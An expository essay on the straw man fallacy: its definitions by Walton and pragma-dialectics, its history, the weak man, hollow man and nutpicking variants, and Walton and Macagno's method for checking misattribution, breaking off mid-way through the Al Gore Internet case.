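# Straw Man Arguments and the Norm of Answering the Strongest Opposing View

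## What is a straw man argument?

A person makes a straw man argument when they attack a view their opponent does not hold and then treat the opponent as refuted. The name compares the substitute view to a dummy stuffed with straw, which is easy to knock over. Logic textbooks class the straw man as an informal fallacy, an error in reasoning that cannot be found by checking an argument's logical form alone.

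Suppose Ana proposes at a town meeting closing the main street to cars on Saturdays. She argues that shop takings rose in a nearby town that did this, and that children could play in the street. Ben replies that banning cars would stop ambulances. Several people nod, and the meeting moves on. Ana had said nothing about ambulances, and emergency vehicles could still use a street closed to cars.

Ben's reply is short, but it contains several moves:

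1. Ana claims that the council should close the main street to cars on Saturdays.
2. Ben puts another claim in its place, that the council should shut the street to every vehicle, ambulances included.
3. Ben refutes this substitute. He does it well, since a street that no ambulance can enter puts lives at risk.
4. Ben leaves the audience to infer that Ana's proposal has fallen.

The last step of Ben's argument fails. His refutation of a total ban is fine, and Ana would probably agree with it. But the faults of a total ban are no reason to reject a Saturday closure unless the two are the same proposal or the closure would lead to a ban. Ben needs that link as a premise but never states it. With the premise added, his argument is: Ana proposes to shut the street to every vehicle; shutting the street to every vehicle is unacceptable; so what Ana proposes is unacceptable. This argument is valid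 but its first premise is false, and without that premise the conclusion does not follow.

This is why the wording of the reply doesn't reveal the fault. If Ana had proposed concrete blocks across both ends of the street, Ben could have said the same thing and been right. Aikin and Casey claim in *Straw Man Arguments* (2022) that straw manning is unique among fallacies in having no particular logical form. A resident who arrives late and hears only Ben can't compare his version with Ana's proposal. As Aikin and Casey point out in *Straw man* (2017), a listener can detect the substitution only by knowing what an accurate version would have been.

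Ana may still be wrong. Takings in the nearby town may have risen for some other reason, or the traffic might only move to a narrower street. Either objection would address one of her reasons, but Ben's reply addresses neither.

### Walton's definition and the Standpoint Rule

Later writers most often start from the analysis by Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who specialised in fallacies. In *The straw man fallacy*, Walton (1996) describes the fault as misrepresenting someone's commitments in order to refute their argument. A commitment is something others can fairly hold a speaker to, because the speaker said it or because it follows plainly from what they said. Walton takes the idea from the logician Charles Hamblin, who pictured a running list of the propositions a person has taken on during a conversation. Ana's list would include the Saturday closure, the claim about takings in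 the nearby town and the claim about children. It would also include some things she did not say aloud, such as that nobody could park a car on the main street on a Saturday, but it would not include a ban on ambulances.

Walton argues that commitment is not a psychological notion. Ana may privately want a town with no motor vehicles, but she proposed a Saturday closure to the meeting, so Ben misrepresents her if he answers her private wish. For the same reason, Ana must answer for what she said earlier, even though a speaker who is present has the best claim to say what her position is now.

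Walton describes the structure of the fallacy using three conditions from a 1983 textbook by Johnson and Blair. The first arguer attributes a position, Q, to the second. The second arguer actually holds a different position, R. The first then criticises Q as though the second held it. In the example, Q is the total ban and R is the Saturday closure.

The last of these conditions excludes much of what people loosely call straw-manning. A neighbour who reports that Ana wants to ban all traffic misrepresents her, but commits the fallacy only if the report serves to attack her position. Walton marks the boundary with an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. People sometimes argue that right and wrong are relative to a culture because Einstein proved that everything is relative. Einstein proved no such thing, so the argument misrepresents him, but its mistake is a bad appeal to authority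 because it cites him as support and doesn't try to refute him.

Walton's standard example is a dispute about pollution law. Bob takes a moderate green position, and Arlene answers that people like him want the planet to be as pristine as it was hundreds of years ago. She says he is therefore committed to abolishing private property and industrial manufacturing, and tells him to imagine the unemployment. As described, Arlene has exaggerated Bob's view into one that nobody could defend. But Walton adds that this judgment depends on what Bob said before, so a realistic version of the case would have to include his actual words. If Bob had just spent half an hour calling for the end of industry, Arlene would have reported his view fairly.

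The other leading account comes from pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst founded in Amsterdam. The school treats argument as a joint attempt to settle a difference of opinion on its merits, and counts any move that breaks the rules of that attempt as a fallacy. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) gives the latest wording of the ten rules. The third, the Standpoint Rule, forbids attacking a standpoint that the other party has not put forward. *Fallacies (1)*, a chapter from one of the school's textbooks, lists setting up a straw man as the violation of this rule.

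The rule exists for a practical reason. Ana and Ben disagreed about Saturdays, but Ben's reply has moved the meeting on to ambulances, on which the two of them agree. Their disagreement about Saturdays is unresolved, and worse, some people now think it is over. Walton makes the same complaint, that a straw man can make a conflict of opinions look resolved when it is not.

Walton's account covers all of a speaker's commitments, including her reasons, while the Standpoint Rule, read strictly, protects only her thesis. If Ben had reported the proposal correctly but claimed that Ana expects children to do the shopping, he would have distorted a reason but not the thesis. Other pragma-dialectical rules can cover this case, such as the Unexpressed Premise Rule, which forbids falsely attributing unstated premises to the other party. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, writing in Dutch about the straw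 man, also mention distorting the opponent's standpoint "or an argument", so the two accounts differ little in practice.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give one crude example and one subtler one. In the first, A remarks that drinking is less harmful than people often think, and B replies that A therefore thinks people can drink as much as they like. The second is real. In April 1986 Stoker, a columnist for the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, wrote about an arson attack on a hotel where the Centrumpartij, a Dutch far-right party, was meeting. Stoker called it a bad sign that the police had arrested 72 antifascists while letting two men from the party, Janmaat and Bruyn, walk free. Three days later the paper printed a letter claiming that Stoker thought the police should have arrested the party's members instead of the antifascists. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst object that finding the contrast disquieting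 is not the same as calling for arrests. Many readers would have missed the difference, as the letter writer apparently did.

From 1996 to 2008, the Amsterdam group tested whether ordinary people, and not only theorists, accept such rules by asking them to rate short dialogues for reasonableness. Van Eemeren and Garssen report that respondents marked down nearly all of the 24 kinds of fallacy tested. These fallacies broke the rules on free expression, the duty to defend a standpoint, argument schemes and drawing conclusions, but not the Standpoint Rule, so the project supports that rule only indirectly.

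### An old fault with a recent place in the textbooks

Walton found that the straw man is a modern addition to the traditional list of informal fallacies. The earliest textbook entry he could trace is in Stuart Chase's *Guides to Straight Thinking* (1956), which describes an arguer who makes a dummy out of a few stray traits of the opponent's view and demolishes it. Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970), the standard scholarly treatment, did not mention the straw man as a distinct type. Walton left open how it entered the curriculum.

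People complained about straw man arguments long before the fallacy got an entry of its own. Aristotle required serious debaters to represent other people's views faithfully, and he noticed that a sophist could use opinions that merely resemble an opponent's. In 1662 Arnauld and Nicole wrote in *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, a French textbook better known as the *Port-Royal Logic*, that "passion or bad faith" leads people to attribute to their opponents something remote from the opponents' actual views. They classed this as *ignoratio elenchi*, Aristotle's name for proving something other than the point at issue. Dufour (2019), in *Old and New Fallacies in Port-Royal Logic*, observes that this is the only version of *ignoratio elenchi* the *Port-Royal Logic* describes, and that it is now called the straw man.

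Arnauld and Nicole used Aristotle as their example of someone who misrepresents an opponent. He had criticised Parmenides and Melissus, two early Greek philosophers, for admitting only one principle of everything, as if they meant a single stuff of which all things are composed. Arnauld and Nicole thought the two philosophers meant God, the single source from which everything originates. Dufour remarks that some present-day readers could accuse the *Logic* of misrepresenting Aristotle in the same way.

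Isaac Watts, a nonconformist minister, uses the image of straw in *Logic*, an English textbook of the 1720s. He writes that disputants who grow heated dress up an opponent's opinion as they please, attack these "images of straw of their own making" with great pomp, and triumph as though they had refuted their opponent. Watts too treats this as a kind of *ignoratio elenchi*. His remedy is to keep to the precise point in dispute and not let the other side wander from it.

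A century later the mathematician Augustus De Morgan described a subtler variety, which Walton counts as a straw man. The critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, draws a conclusion from the two together, and attributes it to the whole party. Everyone who accepts one premise may reject the other, in which case nobody in the party believes the conclusion. Suppose some of Ana's supporters want to close a few streets all week, and others want to close every street in town for less than a week. A critic who says that Ana's side wants every street closed all week is attributing to them a view that none of them holds.

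The phrase has a longer history in ordinary English than in logic. According to World Wide Words' *Man of straw*, a man of straw at the very end of the sixteenth century was a sham or dummy, such as a scarecrow, and the phrase quickly came to cover an invented adverse argument that a debater puts up in order to refute it. The same page dismisses a popular story that the phrase began with bribable witnesses who waited outside courthouses with straw in their shoes. It also records a use in which the straw man is the author's own proposal, put up for others to attack. In the mid-1970s, officials drawing up requirements for what became the programming language Ada, for the US Department of Defense, called their first rough draft Strawman because they expected heavy criticism of it. They named later, sturdier drafts Woodman, Tinman, Ironman and Steelman.

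### Misunderstanding, reductio and ridicule

Ben may simply have misheard. Definitions of the straw man differ on motive. Walton's "in order to refute" suggests a purpose, whereas the Standpoint Rule does not mention one, and Oswald and Lewiński (2014) call the straw man an unreasonable reinterpretation that is only "sometimes manipulative". Walton himself speaks of "deception or error", since a speaker's position can be hard to determine. It seems best to judge Ben's argument separately from his honesty. His argument did not refute Ana's proposal, however sincere he was, but one reply is not enough to establish whether he was dishonest.

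Not every misunderstanding is a straw man. If Ben had asked Ana whether ambulances could still get through, he would have had the same wrong idea but committed no fallacy, because he would not have claimed to refute anything. If he repeats the ambulance point after Ana has explained that emergency vehicles are exempt, he can no longer say he misheard. The University of Arizona's *Straw Man Arguments*, a textbook chapter, accepts that people can create straw men through legitimate misunderstanding, but treats frequent misrepresentation as a likely sign of strategy.

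A reductio ad absurdum is harder to tell from a straw man, because it too ends with the critic presenting something ridiculous that the opponent never said. In a reductio, the critic derives an absurd consequence from a claim and rejects the claim on that ground. The University of Texas' *Reductio ad Absurdum* gives the example that the earth can't be flat, because if it were, people would be falling off the edges. Walton considers drawing unwelcome consequences from an opponent's position an inherently reasonable way to argue.

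Suppose Ana had said that the council should close any street where children could play. Ben could answer that children could play on every street in town, so her principle would close them all and nobody could drive home. Ben would not be misrepresenting Ana, even though she never said that nobody should drive home, because that result follows from what she did say. She would have to drop the principle or narrow it.

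The actual Ana offered children's play only as one reason for closing one street on one day. If Ben supplies the missing "any street where children could play" for her and then reduces that to absurdity, he is attacking a straw man again. Walton warns that a critic who fills in an unstated premise can easily write "all" where the speaker would have accepted only "generally, with exceptions", and the exceptionless version is much easier to refute. Arlene's speech to Bob makes a similar mistake. Like a reductio, it has a "therefore" and ends with an alarming consequence, but it does not start from Bob's position.

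So an opponent's protests don't settle whether an argument is a straw man either. Arnauld and Nicole include in their sophism the habit of imputing to people consequences "we imagine can be drawn from their doctrines", although those people disavow them. The word "imagine" is important because people also disavow the consequence drawn in a good reductio, which is what gives the reductio its force. If the consequence does follow from what they said, disowning it is not enough, and they have to give something up.

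Ridicule can distort a view without being a straw man. Ben might say that Ana won't be happy until everyone rides to work on a donkey. This grossly distorts her view, but if the room laughs and he then turns to the figures from the nearby town, he has not offered the donkey as a refutation. In *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) give an example with no dispute, in which a music teacher tells a pupil that his intonation sounds like a tortured cat. The teacher exaggerates to draw the pupil's attention to a real fault, and they see no fallacy in it. Mockery can also be accurate. Ben could sneer at the idea of children playing in the main street, which Ana did propose, and he would be rude without misstating anything. The joke becomes a straw man when it replaces a reply, so that people leave the meeting believing that Ana proposed donkeys, or something close to that, and that Ben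 has dealt with her proposal.

Ben's reply to Ana is the standard form of straw man, in which a critic restates a particular person's claim inaccurately and then refutes the restatement. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this the representational straw man. The term "straw man" also covers the weak man, in which the critic treats a real but poor argument as the other side's best, and the hollow man, in which the critic invents a view and credits it to "some people".

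Two terms for better ways of treating an opponent's argument come up often in this literature. The principle of charity is the rule that one should choose a plausible reading of a speaker's words that makes the speaker reasonable. Following it, Ben would take "closed to cars" to leave room for ambulances. A steel man is a version of an opponent's argument that the critic has made stronger than the original. Ben would be building one if he found better evidence for Ana's view than her example of one nearby town, then tried to answer that stronger argument.

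## What forms does a straw man take, and when is each one a fallacy?

Ben misled the town meeting by getting Ana's proposal wrong, which is the textbook straw man. He could have misled it just as badly while quoting every speaker accurately, or by inventing an opposing view. Talisse and Aikin (2006) added the accurate form, the weak man, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. Aikin and John Casey added the invented form, the hollow man, in 2011.

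### The representational straw man

Ben's ambulance reply is the textbook form of the straw man. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey illustrate this form with a dispute about hiring. Candidates for philosophy jobs in the United States practically had to attend interviews at the eastern meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Philo reports that many people want the association to amend this system because it is expensive, inconvenient and stressful for everyone involved. Sophia replies that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable, so they should reject the suggestion.

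Sophia has changed one verb, from "amend" to "abandon", and she never addresses the expense or the stress. The change can be smaller still. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, borrows an example from the argumentation theorist Marcin Lewiński. One diner says he won't go back to a restaurant because the food was bland and overpriced. His companion answers that he himself didn't find it inedible. Nobody had said it was inedible, but both words are complaints about food, and a half-attentive listener will accept the second in place of the first.

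### The weak man

Suppose that Colin, another supporter of the Saturday closure, tells the meeting that exhaust fumes killed the town's elms. Ben quotes him word for word, correctly explains that a fungus killed the elms, adds that Colin's claim is the sort of thinking behind the closure, and sits down. Colin did say it and does support the closure, but Ben has not answered what Ana said about shop takings and children.

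Another Panacea's *The Weak Man Fallacy* quotes Talisse and Aikin's definition of a weak man as an attack on one of the opposition's weakest arguments or weakest proponents. Ben attacked a weak proponent. In Aikin and Casey's own example, from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a single proponent gives several arguments. Serenity defends locavorism, the movement for eating local and seasonal food, because she says this kind of farming does not depend on petroleum-intensive fertiliser, does not require shipping food across the country, and sustains local farm economies. Archer answers that it saves very little transport fuel and concludes that "Locavorism is loco".

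Archer may be right about the fuel, but each of Serenity's reasons supports her conclusion separately, so refuting the one about transport leaves the others intact. It would be different if her reasons depended on each other. Suppose she had argued that people should eat locally because transporting food burns a great deal of fuel and the country must cut its fuel use wherever it can. Archer could then defeat the whole argument by refuting either premise, and it would be sensible to pick the weaker one.

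The weak man is puzzling because the critic reports everything accurately. Ben quoted Colin exactly, so if the straw man is a kind of misrepresentation, it isn't obvious what Ben has misrepresented.

Aikin and Casey draw their answer from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, for instance by saying things that are true and relevant, and that listeners therefore take a speaker to mean more than the words strictly say. If a friend tells you she ate some of the biscuits, you gather that she left a few. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature. In the same way, people at the meeting assume that Ben is trying to help them decide about Saturdays, and someone trying to help would answer the strongest argument for the closure. Because Ben answered only Colin, they gather that Ben, who has presumably thought about it, regards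 Colin's argument as the best one on offer. That is false, although Ben never said it. In their 2017 chapter, Aikin and Casey say more generally that straw manning misrepresents the overall intellectual situation in an area of dispute.

A speaker can cancel an implicature, which provides a good test of the account. If Ben had said "I haven't looked at Ana's figures, but I can tell you that a fungus killed the elms", nobody would have taken the elms for the main issue. Aikin and Casey describe a similar case, in which Brad mentions that he has heard many arguments against gay marriage. Angelina says that she heard a particularly bad one from a blogger, who argued that if homosexuals could marry, nothing would prevent him from marrying his box turtle. She has picked what is probably the worst argument available, but she calls it bad and doesn't suggest that the others are like it. Aikin and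 Casey see no fallacy here, and think that dealing with such an argument first may improve the rest of the discussion.

When the speaker does not cancel the implicature, a listener will have trouble noticing anything wrong. Yvonne Raley and Talisse wrote in Scientific American in 2008 that the listener has to know a lot more about the situation to imagine what the speaker has left out. Checking a quotation only requires finding the original, but to catch Ben's omission the listener must already know that Ana had better arguments.

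The weak man overlaps with hasty generalisation, the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole group from a few unrepresentative cases, but an argument can be typical of a side and still be a weak man. Suppose forty of Ana's fifty supporters believe the story about the elms. Ben could then fairly say that most of her supporters have a silly reason for backing her. He would still be wrong to treat the closure as refuted, because what matters is whether a good argument supports it, and Ana may have one even if hardly anyone else has noticed. A critic who uses a weak man implies that he has answered the best case for the view, whereas a hasty generalisation is about the usual case.

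### Nutpicking and the other members of the group

Nutpicking is closer to hasty generalisation, because it targets opponents more than their view. In 2006 Kevin Drum, then a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, held a contest to name the practice of searching open comment threads for a few cranks to use as evidence that liberals are crazy. A reader called BlueMan won with "nutpicking". In *Nutpicking*, Drum calls the practice lazy and self-refuting, because if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence you can find, the craziness you are complaining about can't be very widespread.

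Drum's objection works only for a reader who knows how the critic found the comments, and nutpickers don't usually mention the search. Someone who sees three lurid quotations, and none of the thousand dull comments the critic scrolled past, has no reason to suspect that the lurid ones are rare.

Drum later widened the term. In Mother Jones' *Go Forth and Nutpick No More* (2019), he complained that many reporters now trawl Twitter for performative comments without checking whether the author has any serious following. *Nutpicking Fallacy*, on the popular reference site Logically Fallacious, makes an exception for groups in which the "nut" is typical, and gives flat-earthers as an example. This seems right, since a generalisation is hasty only if the cases mislead. The same page adds that selection can also flatter a group, since news stories about heroic police officers who save babies are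 no more typical of the police than stories about bad ones.

Scott Alexander, a blogger from the online rationalist community, considers how such arguments affect the other members of the group. His Slate Star Codex post *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) defines the weak man more narrowly than Talisse and Aikin do, as a terrible argument that only a few unrepresentative people hold. His main example is an atheist who argues against religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation that pickets funerals. Alexander thinks ordinary believers would feel attacked, with reason, even if the atheist did not imply that Westboro is typical and said only that he hates religious people who are rabidly certain that all their enemies will burn in Hell. He compares this to the remark "I hate black thugs who rob people", which is unlikely to reassure a black reader who has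 never robbed anybody.

This example is awkward for the Gricean account. The speaker has limited his claim, so he has neither said nor implied anything false about the rest of the group, yet Alexander expects the harm to continue. He gives two reasons. First, people think of a category through its central examples, so a sparrow seems more of a bird than an ostrich does. Someone who constantly hears about Fred Phelps, Westboro's founder, will come to think of him when they think of religion. If a whole culture thinks this way, anyone who wants to argue for religion will first have to explain that they don't picket funerals. Second, people who have watched a terrible argument for an idea lose are more likely to doubt the idea when they hear a better argument for it. Alexander calls this the inoculation effect.

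Alexander imagines a Jew in czarist Russia who hears, on successive days, about a Jewish man who murdered a Christian child, about the Jews who killed Christ, and about greedy Jewish bankers. Each time, objecting would seem pedantic or touchy. Then he falls out with a neighbour over a loan, and the neighbour tells him to give up because everyone will side with the Christian. The "superweapon" of the title is the combined effect of such remarks. Alexander argues that anyone who sees this coming has a motive to defend members of their own group whom they dislike. He uses this to explain why a woman who had carefully researched her own autism took offence at an attack on people who diagnose themselves frivolously.

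Alexander also sees the opposite danger, that a fair complaint will be dismissed. If Westboro's members were throwing bricks through an atheist's window, the atheist would be entitled to complain about them, and it would be absurd for other believers to ask him to stop because he was making them look bad. Alexander gives no rule for telling this complaint from a smear, and it seems unlikely that the words alone could distinguish them.

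His evidence is a set of invented or retold cases, which show how the harm could happen but not how often it does. He can also be quick to assign motives. He concludes that the woman who attacked careless self-diagnosers had meant to attack the careful ones all along. His reason is that she never told the one who objected that the attack wasn't about her. But he does show that a remark can hurt a group without containing any error of reasoning. The atheist with the broken window may have a reason to choose his words carefully if his complaint makes life harder for Episcopalians, but he has not committed a fallacy.

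### The hollow man and the burning man

Ben has another option, which requires no research. He can tell the meeting that some people in this town won't be happy until every car is on the scrap heap, and that he needs his car to get to work. Nobody in the town has said anything like this, but several people turn to look at Ana.

In a hollow man, the critic invents a silly position, attributes it to a vaguely described opponent and refutes it. Aikin and Casey's example comes from the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Peggy Noonan, writing in March 2012 during a controversy over the broadcaster Rush Limbaugh's offensive remarks. Noonan asked why the left would be worse. She answered that "some left-wing men" think that being on the correct side on abortion gives them a licence to insult women in public life. She then wrote out their supposed reasoning in the first person, with the imaginary speaker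 saying that he would let women kill children up to the age of fifteen. Noonan names nobody who had said this or anything like it.

The word "some" protects the speaker. Aikin and Casey remark that hiding the opponent's identity clears the speaker of the charge of lying. It also leaves nobody in a position to object. Ana could correct Ben about the ambulances because he had named her, but if she denies wanting cars on the scrap heap, she seems to admit that the remark was about her.

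An opponent described vaguely may still be real, though. American presidents by custom do not name their opponents in a State of the Union address, but those opponents exist. Some resident may also turn out to want every car scrapped, and Ben's remark would then be a weak man, whether or not he knew of this person when he made it.

Aikin and Talisse have since described a "burning man", which combines several of these forms. The critic builds one composite figure from distorted and extreme views across the other side, then attacks it as a spectacle for people who already agree. It adds scale more than a new kind of mistake. De Morgan's critic did the same thing on a smaller scale by joining one faction's premise to another's and blaming the whole party for the result.

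### Is distortion enough?

A critic can distort a view, select a bad argument or invent one without arguing badly. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey call all three potentially useful tools and hold that none of them is what makes a straw man fallacious. On their account, a straw man becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to end an argument too early and to attack the opponent's competence without justification. Noonan's column does both, since it presents left-wing men as people whose views are not worth discussing. They read Sophia's reply the same way, because she makes the reformers look like extremists and treats the matter as settled.

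Aikin and Casey support this mainly with examples from teaching. The music teacher's remark about the tortured cat is a weak test, because the pupil has not argued for anything and so there is no view to misrepresent or argument to close. A better example is a philosophy seminar in which a student says that lying is sometimes right, and the teacher replies, "So I may lie to you about your grade whenever I like?" and waits. The teacher knowingly exaggerates the claim, but this leaves the student to work out what limit she meant and improves the discussion. Aikin and Casey's account is right that this is not a fallacy.

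Their example of the hollow man is the logic textbook. The exercises in almost any introductory text are full of invented arguments that few sensible people would make, because it is easier to teach the form of an argument without pinning the failure on anyone in particular. That seems harmless, and it hardly counts as a hollow man on their own definition, which requires the critic to credit the invented view to a supposedly real opponent. It might become one if the book credited every bad argument to a vegetarian, since students could conclude that vegetarians reason badly.

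The syllabus is the hardest of the teaching cases. In *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), Brian Ribeiro considers whether professors could be seen as "sometimes" committing the selection form (the weak man) in their regular teaching. Aikin and Casey cite him to support the point that moves with the same form as a straw man occur frequently in classrooms, because a text is historically interesting, easy to teach or available. It would be a straw man of Ribeiro to say he claims that philosophy teachers constantly distort the views they teach, because his question is about whom teachers choose to discuss, and a teacher can choose a weak opponent and still report that opponent's view accurately.

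A lecturer might assign an eighteenth-century argument for the existence of God because it is short and clear, and the class might find its flaws within an hour. If she says that later writers have tried to fix them, the exercise is useful. If she moves on to the next topic, many students will conclude that this is the best argument believers have, and most will never take another philosophy course. The philosopher Edward Feser (2009), objecting to how introductory books treat Thomas Aquinas, points out that unwary readers naturally assume a philosopher will have avoided fallacies and will understand the ideas under criticism. In Grice's terms, an implicature depends mostly on the listener's trust, and students trust their teachers more than a town meeting trusts Ben. By Aikin and Casey's test, the lecturer commits a fallacy only if she moves on, because she then treats the argument as settled.

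The idea of premature closure works well, but the requirement about competence works less well, as a case from Stevens shows. In the early 1970s, Susan leaves her job because of what people would later call sexual harassment, a term that neither she nor anyone around her has yet. Her elderly father, who depends on her income, asks her to justify herself, and she gives him a jumbled account of what happened. He replies that there are annoying people in every job. He may add that he understands her feelings and that a little flirting is normal. Susan can't say what is wrong with this, so she accepts that her reasons were poor and begs for her job back the next day.

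Her father has replaced harassment with annoyance and refuted that. He probably did so innocently, and he may have been kind throughout. He closes the argument, but he does not treat his daughter as a fool or as unworthy of a hearing. If a straw man is a fallacy only when it impugns the opponent's competence, then this one is not a fallacy. Yet it does what a straw man does, and Stevens thinks it also does something worse, since the father's version of Susan's reasons may replace her own in her memory. It also needs no audience, although several theorists hold that a straw man can fool only a third party, because nobody can be persuaded that they meant something they did not.

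Aikin and Casey could reply that the father does slight Susan's competence, because he implies that she left her job for a bad reason. But every refutation implies that the opponent had a bad reason. If that is enough to impugn someone, the requirement excludes almost nothing and could be dropped.

Their account also excuses misrepresentation of people who deserve little attention. They accept that it is sometimes permissible, even necessary, to dismiss a view with cursory arguments. Suppose Colin returns every month with a new theory about the elms, and the meeting is entitled to stop listening. Ben dismisses him by quoting a theory Colin never held. The discussion does not end too early and the low opinion of Colin is fair, so Ben passes both of their tests. But he has still not refuted what Colin said, and his argument adds nothing to the good reasons the meeting already had for moving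 on.

In practice, it is also hard to judge whether Archer closed the argument prematurely, because that depends on whether locavorism deserved more discussion, which is close to what he and Serenity disagree about. Archer can sincerely say that he gave it as much time as it deserved.

Some distortions neither end a discussion nor belittle anyone. Suppose a historian admires a dead philosopher, misreads one of his arguments, refutes the misreading, and adds that the philosopher's other arguments remain as strong as ever. On a strict reading, Aikin and Casey's account does not count this as a fallacy. They can avoid that result by treating the loss of a single argument as a closure, since the historian has told readers that they need not consider it again. This extension is reasonable, and it brings their account close to Stevens's definition, in which the critic misrepresents an argument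 so that it is easier to object to, criticises the replacement, and then acts as though the original had been refuted.

The definition needs widening to include the weak man and the hollow man, because a critic can use either without misstating anyone's argument. A straw man is a fallacy when the critic answers only a distorted, inferior or invented substitute for a view or argument, then acts as though the original had been defeated. By this definition, Susan's father and the historian commit the fallacy, and so does Ben in his treatment of Colin. Angelina, the seminar teacher and the lecturer who mentions the later writers do not, because none of them acts as though a view or argument had been defeated when it had not. Insulting the opponent's competence makes a straw man worse, because people may stop listening to the opponent, but Ben can commit the fallacy while being polite.

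## How can a reader tell whether a view has been misrepresented?

Anyone at the meeting could check Ben's version of Ana's proposal, because they had all heard her and she had spoken for only a minute. Most accusations of straw-manning concern longer and messier material, such as a book, a decade of speeches or a long-running quarrel. The critic insists that he described his opponent's view correctly, the opponent denies it, and the reader has to decide who is right.

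### Why the charge is hard to settle

People leave out much of what they mean, so comparing the critic's wording with the speaker's is not enough. Müller (2020), in *Non-propositional meanings and commitment attribution*, discusses Amy, who is asked how a party went and answers that there weren't enough drinks and everyone left early. A listener would understand that she means alcohol, that it ran short at the party, and that people left for that reason. She said none of this, but a friend who reports that people left because the alcohol ran out has represented her fairly.

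It is harder to tell whether a hint has been misrepresented. A speaker can cancel a hint immediately. For example, someone who says that Joe Biden lives "somewhere in Delaware" hints that they don't know the address, but can cancel the hint by giving it. Taking back a hint after people have reacted to it is harder. Müller's example is Donald Trump's remark in the 2016 campaign that if Hillary Clinton got to pick her judges, there would be nothing people could do, although maybe there was for "the Second Amendment people", meaning gun owners. Many listeners heard a suggestion of violence, and the press mocked Trump's attempt to deny it. The mockery is weak evidence against his denial, since a hostile press might have mocked any answer he gave. Müller's better argument is that the remark would have had little point if it concerned only voting, because gun owners have no more votes than anyone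 else.

Speakers must answer for some of what they imply, but not for everything a listener might infer. Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, grade commitments by how hard they are to disown. A speaker can't deny what her words logically entail without contradicting herself, but she can deny a hint. They give the example of a woman talking to her husband. If she says "Buy me a necklace", she has plainly asked for one. If she admires a necklace and says she would love one, she has still asked, but less directly. If she remarks only that a necklace is made of gold, and he tells his friends that she demanded jewellery, he has attributed more to her than she has to answer for.

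People also change their claims during a discussion. Suppose Ana first proposed closing every street in the centre, then settled for the main street after hearing objections. Ben could quote her first proposal exactly and still misrepresent her current one. He could, however, fairly use the same quotation to complain that she has changed her mind.

### Walton and Macagno's method

Walton and Macagno start with a textbook example. A citizen argues for a ban on beer and wine advertisements on radio and television because they encourage teenagers to drink, often with disastrous consequences. A representative of the alcohol industry replies that you can't get people to give up drinking, since they have been doing it for thousands of years. The representative has refuted a proposal to stop people drinking, which the citizen did not make.

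To test a charge like this one, Walton and Macagno give a procedure in nine steps, which reduce to the following:

1. Identify the claim that the critic attacked.
2. Decide whether the critic treated it as the speaker's conclusion, as one of her premises, or as the link between the two.
3. Look for a quotation or other text that shows what the speaker said.
4. If there is none, require the critic to find some. A critic who can't do so loses.
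5. If there is a text, compare the two claims and see whether the attacked claim can be derived from the speaker's words.
6. If the two are close enough, dismiss the charge. If they aren't, and the text shows it, the critic has attacked a straw man.

The decision about conclusion, premise or link matters because a critic can misrepresent any of them. The alcohol representative changed the conclusion. Walton and Macagno take another example from Lewiński and Oswald, in which a speaker calls the government's social policies inefficient because a number of scientific studies, including a recent one, exposed major faults. The critic answers that it is funny to say so on the basis of just one study. He has kept the conclusion but reduced the evidence for it to a single study. In a third example, a speaker explains that a motion won a majority but failed because there was no quorum, and the critic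 laments that majority rule no longer applies in parliament. The critic has treated a rule with ordinary exceptions as if it had none.

Walton and Macagno point out a complication even in the beer example. Teenagers are people, so if nobody can get people to stop drinking, nobody can get teenagers to stop either. The representative's reply therefore has some bearing on the citizen's argument, but not much. The citizen said that advertisements encourage teenagers to drink, and they could do that even if some teenagers would drink anyway.

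For longer texts, Walton and Macagno recommend a two-column table like the one the historian A. J. P. Taylor published in 1961. Hugh Trevor-Roper had harshly reviewed Taylor's book *The Origins of the Second World War*. In his reply, "How to Quote: Exercises for Beginners", Taylor listed eleven statements from the review in the left column and the passages of the book that he thought they distorted in the right. In one row, Trevor-Roper reports that according to Taylor the western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's "modest demands". In the passage opposite, Taylor writes that a German visitor advised the British in July 1939 that Hitler took notice only of deeds, and that the British ignored this advice and struck the wrong balance between firmness and conciliation. He doesn't call the demands modest or say that anyone should have conceded them.

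Trevor-Roper answered that he had been summarising a thesis, and that a summary draws on many passages and can't be matched to single quotations. He added that Taylor's inconsistencies made the thesis hard to pin down. He then defended some rows of Taylor's table, but not the one about Hitler's demands. Walton and Macagno accept his point about summaries but still find his reply weak. Taylor chose the passages in the right-hand column, so his table could show only that those passages did not support the review. But Trevor-Roper was free to cite passages that did, and for the row about Hitler's demands he cited none. Walton and Macagno hold that whoever reports a view must be able to show that the words and their context support the report, a duty they call the burden of quotation.

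### A worked case: Al Gore and the Internet

In 1999 a joke went round that Al Gore, then U.S. Vice President, had claimed to have invented the Internet. His opponents used it to suggest that he exaggerated or lied. Walton and Macagno treat this short case as harder than it looks.

Critics attacked Al Gore, saying he had claimed to have invented the Internet. People traced the story to a CNN interview on 9 March 1999, in which Wolf Blitzer asked Gore what distinguished him from a rival for the presidential nomination. Gore replied that during his service in Congress "I took the initiative in creating the Internet", and went on to mention initiatives on economic growth, the environment and education. Readers can therefore compare the accusation with his words and consider whether saying he took the initiative in creating the Internet amounts to saying he created it.

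Walton and Macagno find that, in ordinary usage, saying someone took the initiative in doing something sometimes implies that they did it and sometimes doesn't. If someone says that Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb, nobody concludes that he built it, because everybody knows his part was to back the scientists. But if someone says that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening the court of arbitration at The Hague, it seems reasonable to conclude that he opened it.

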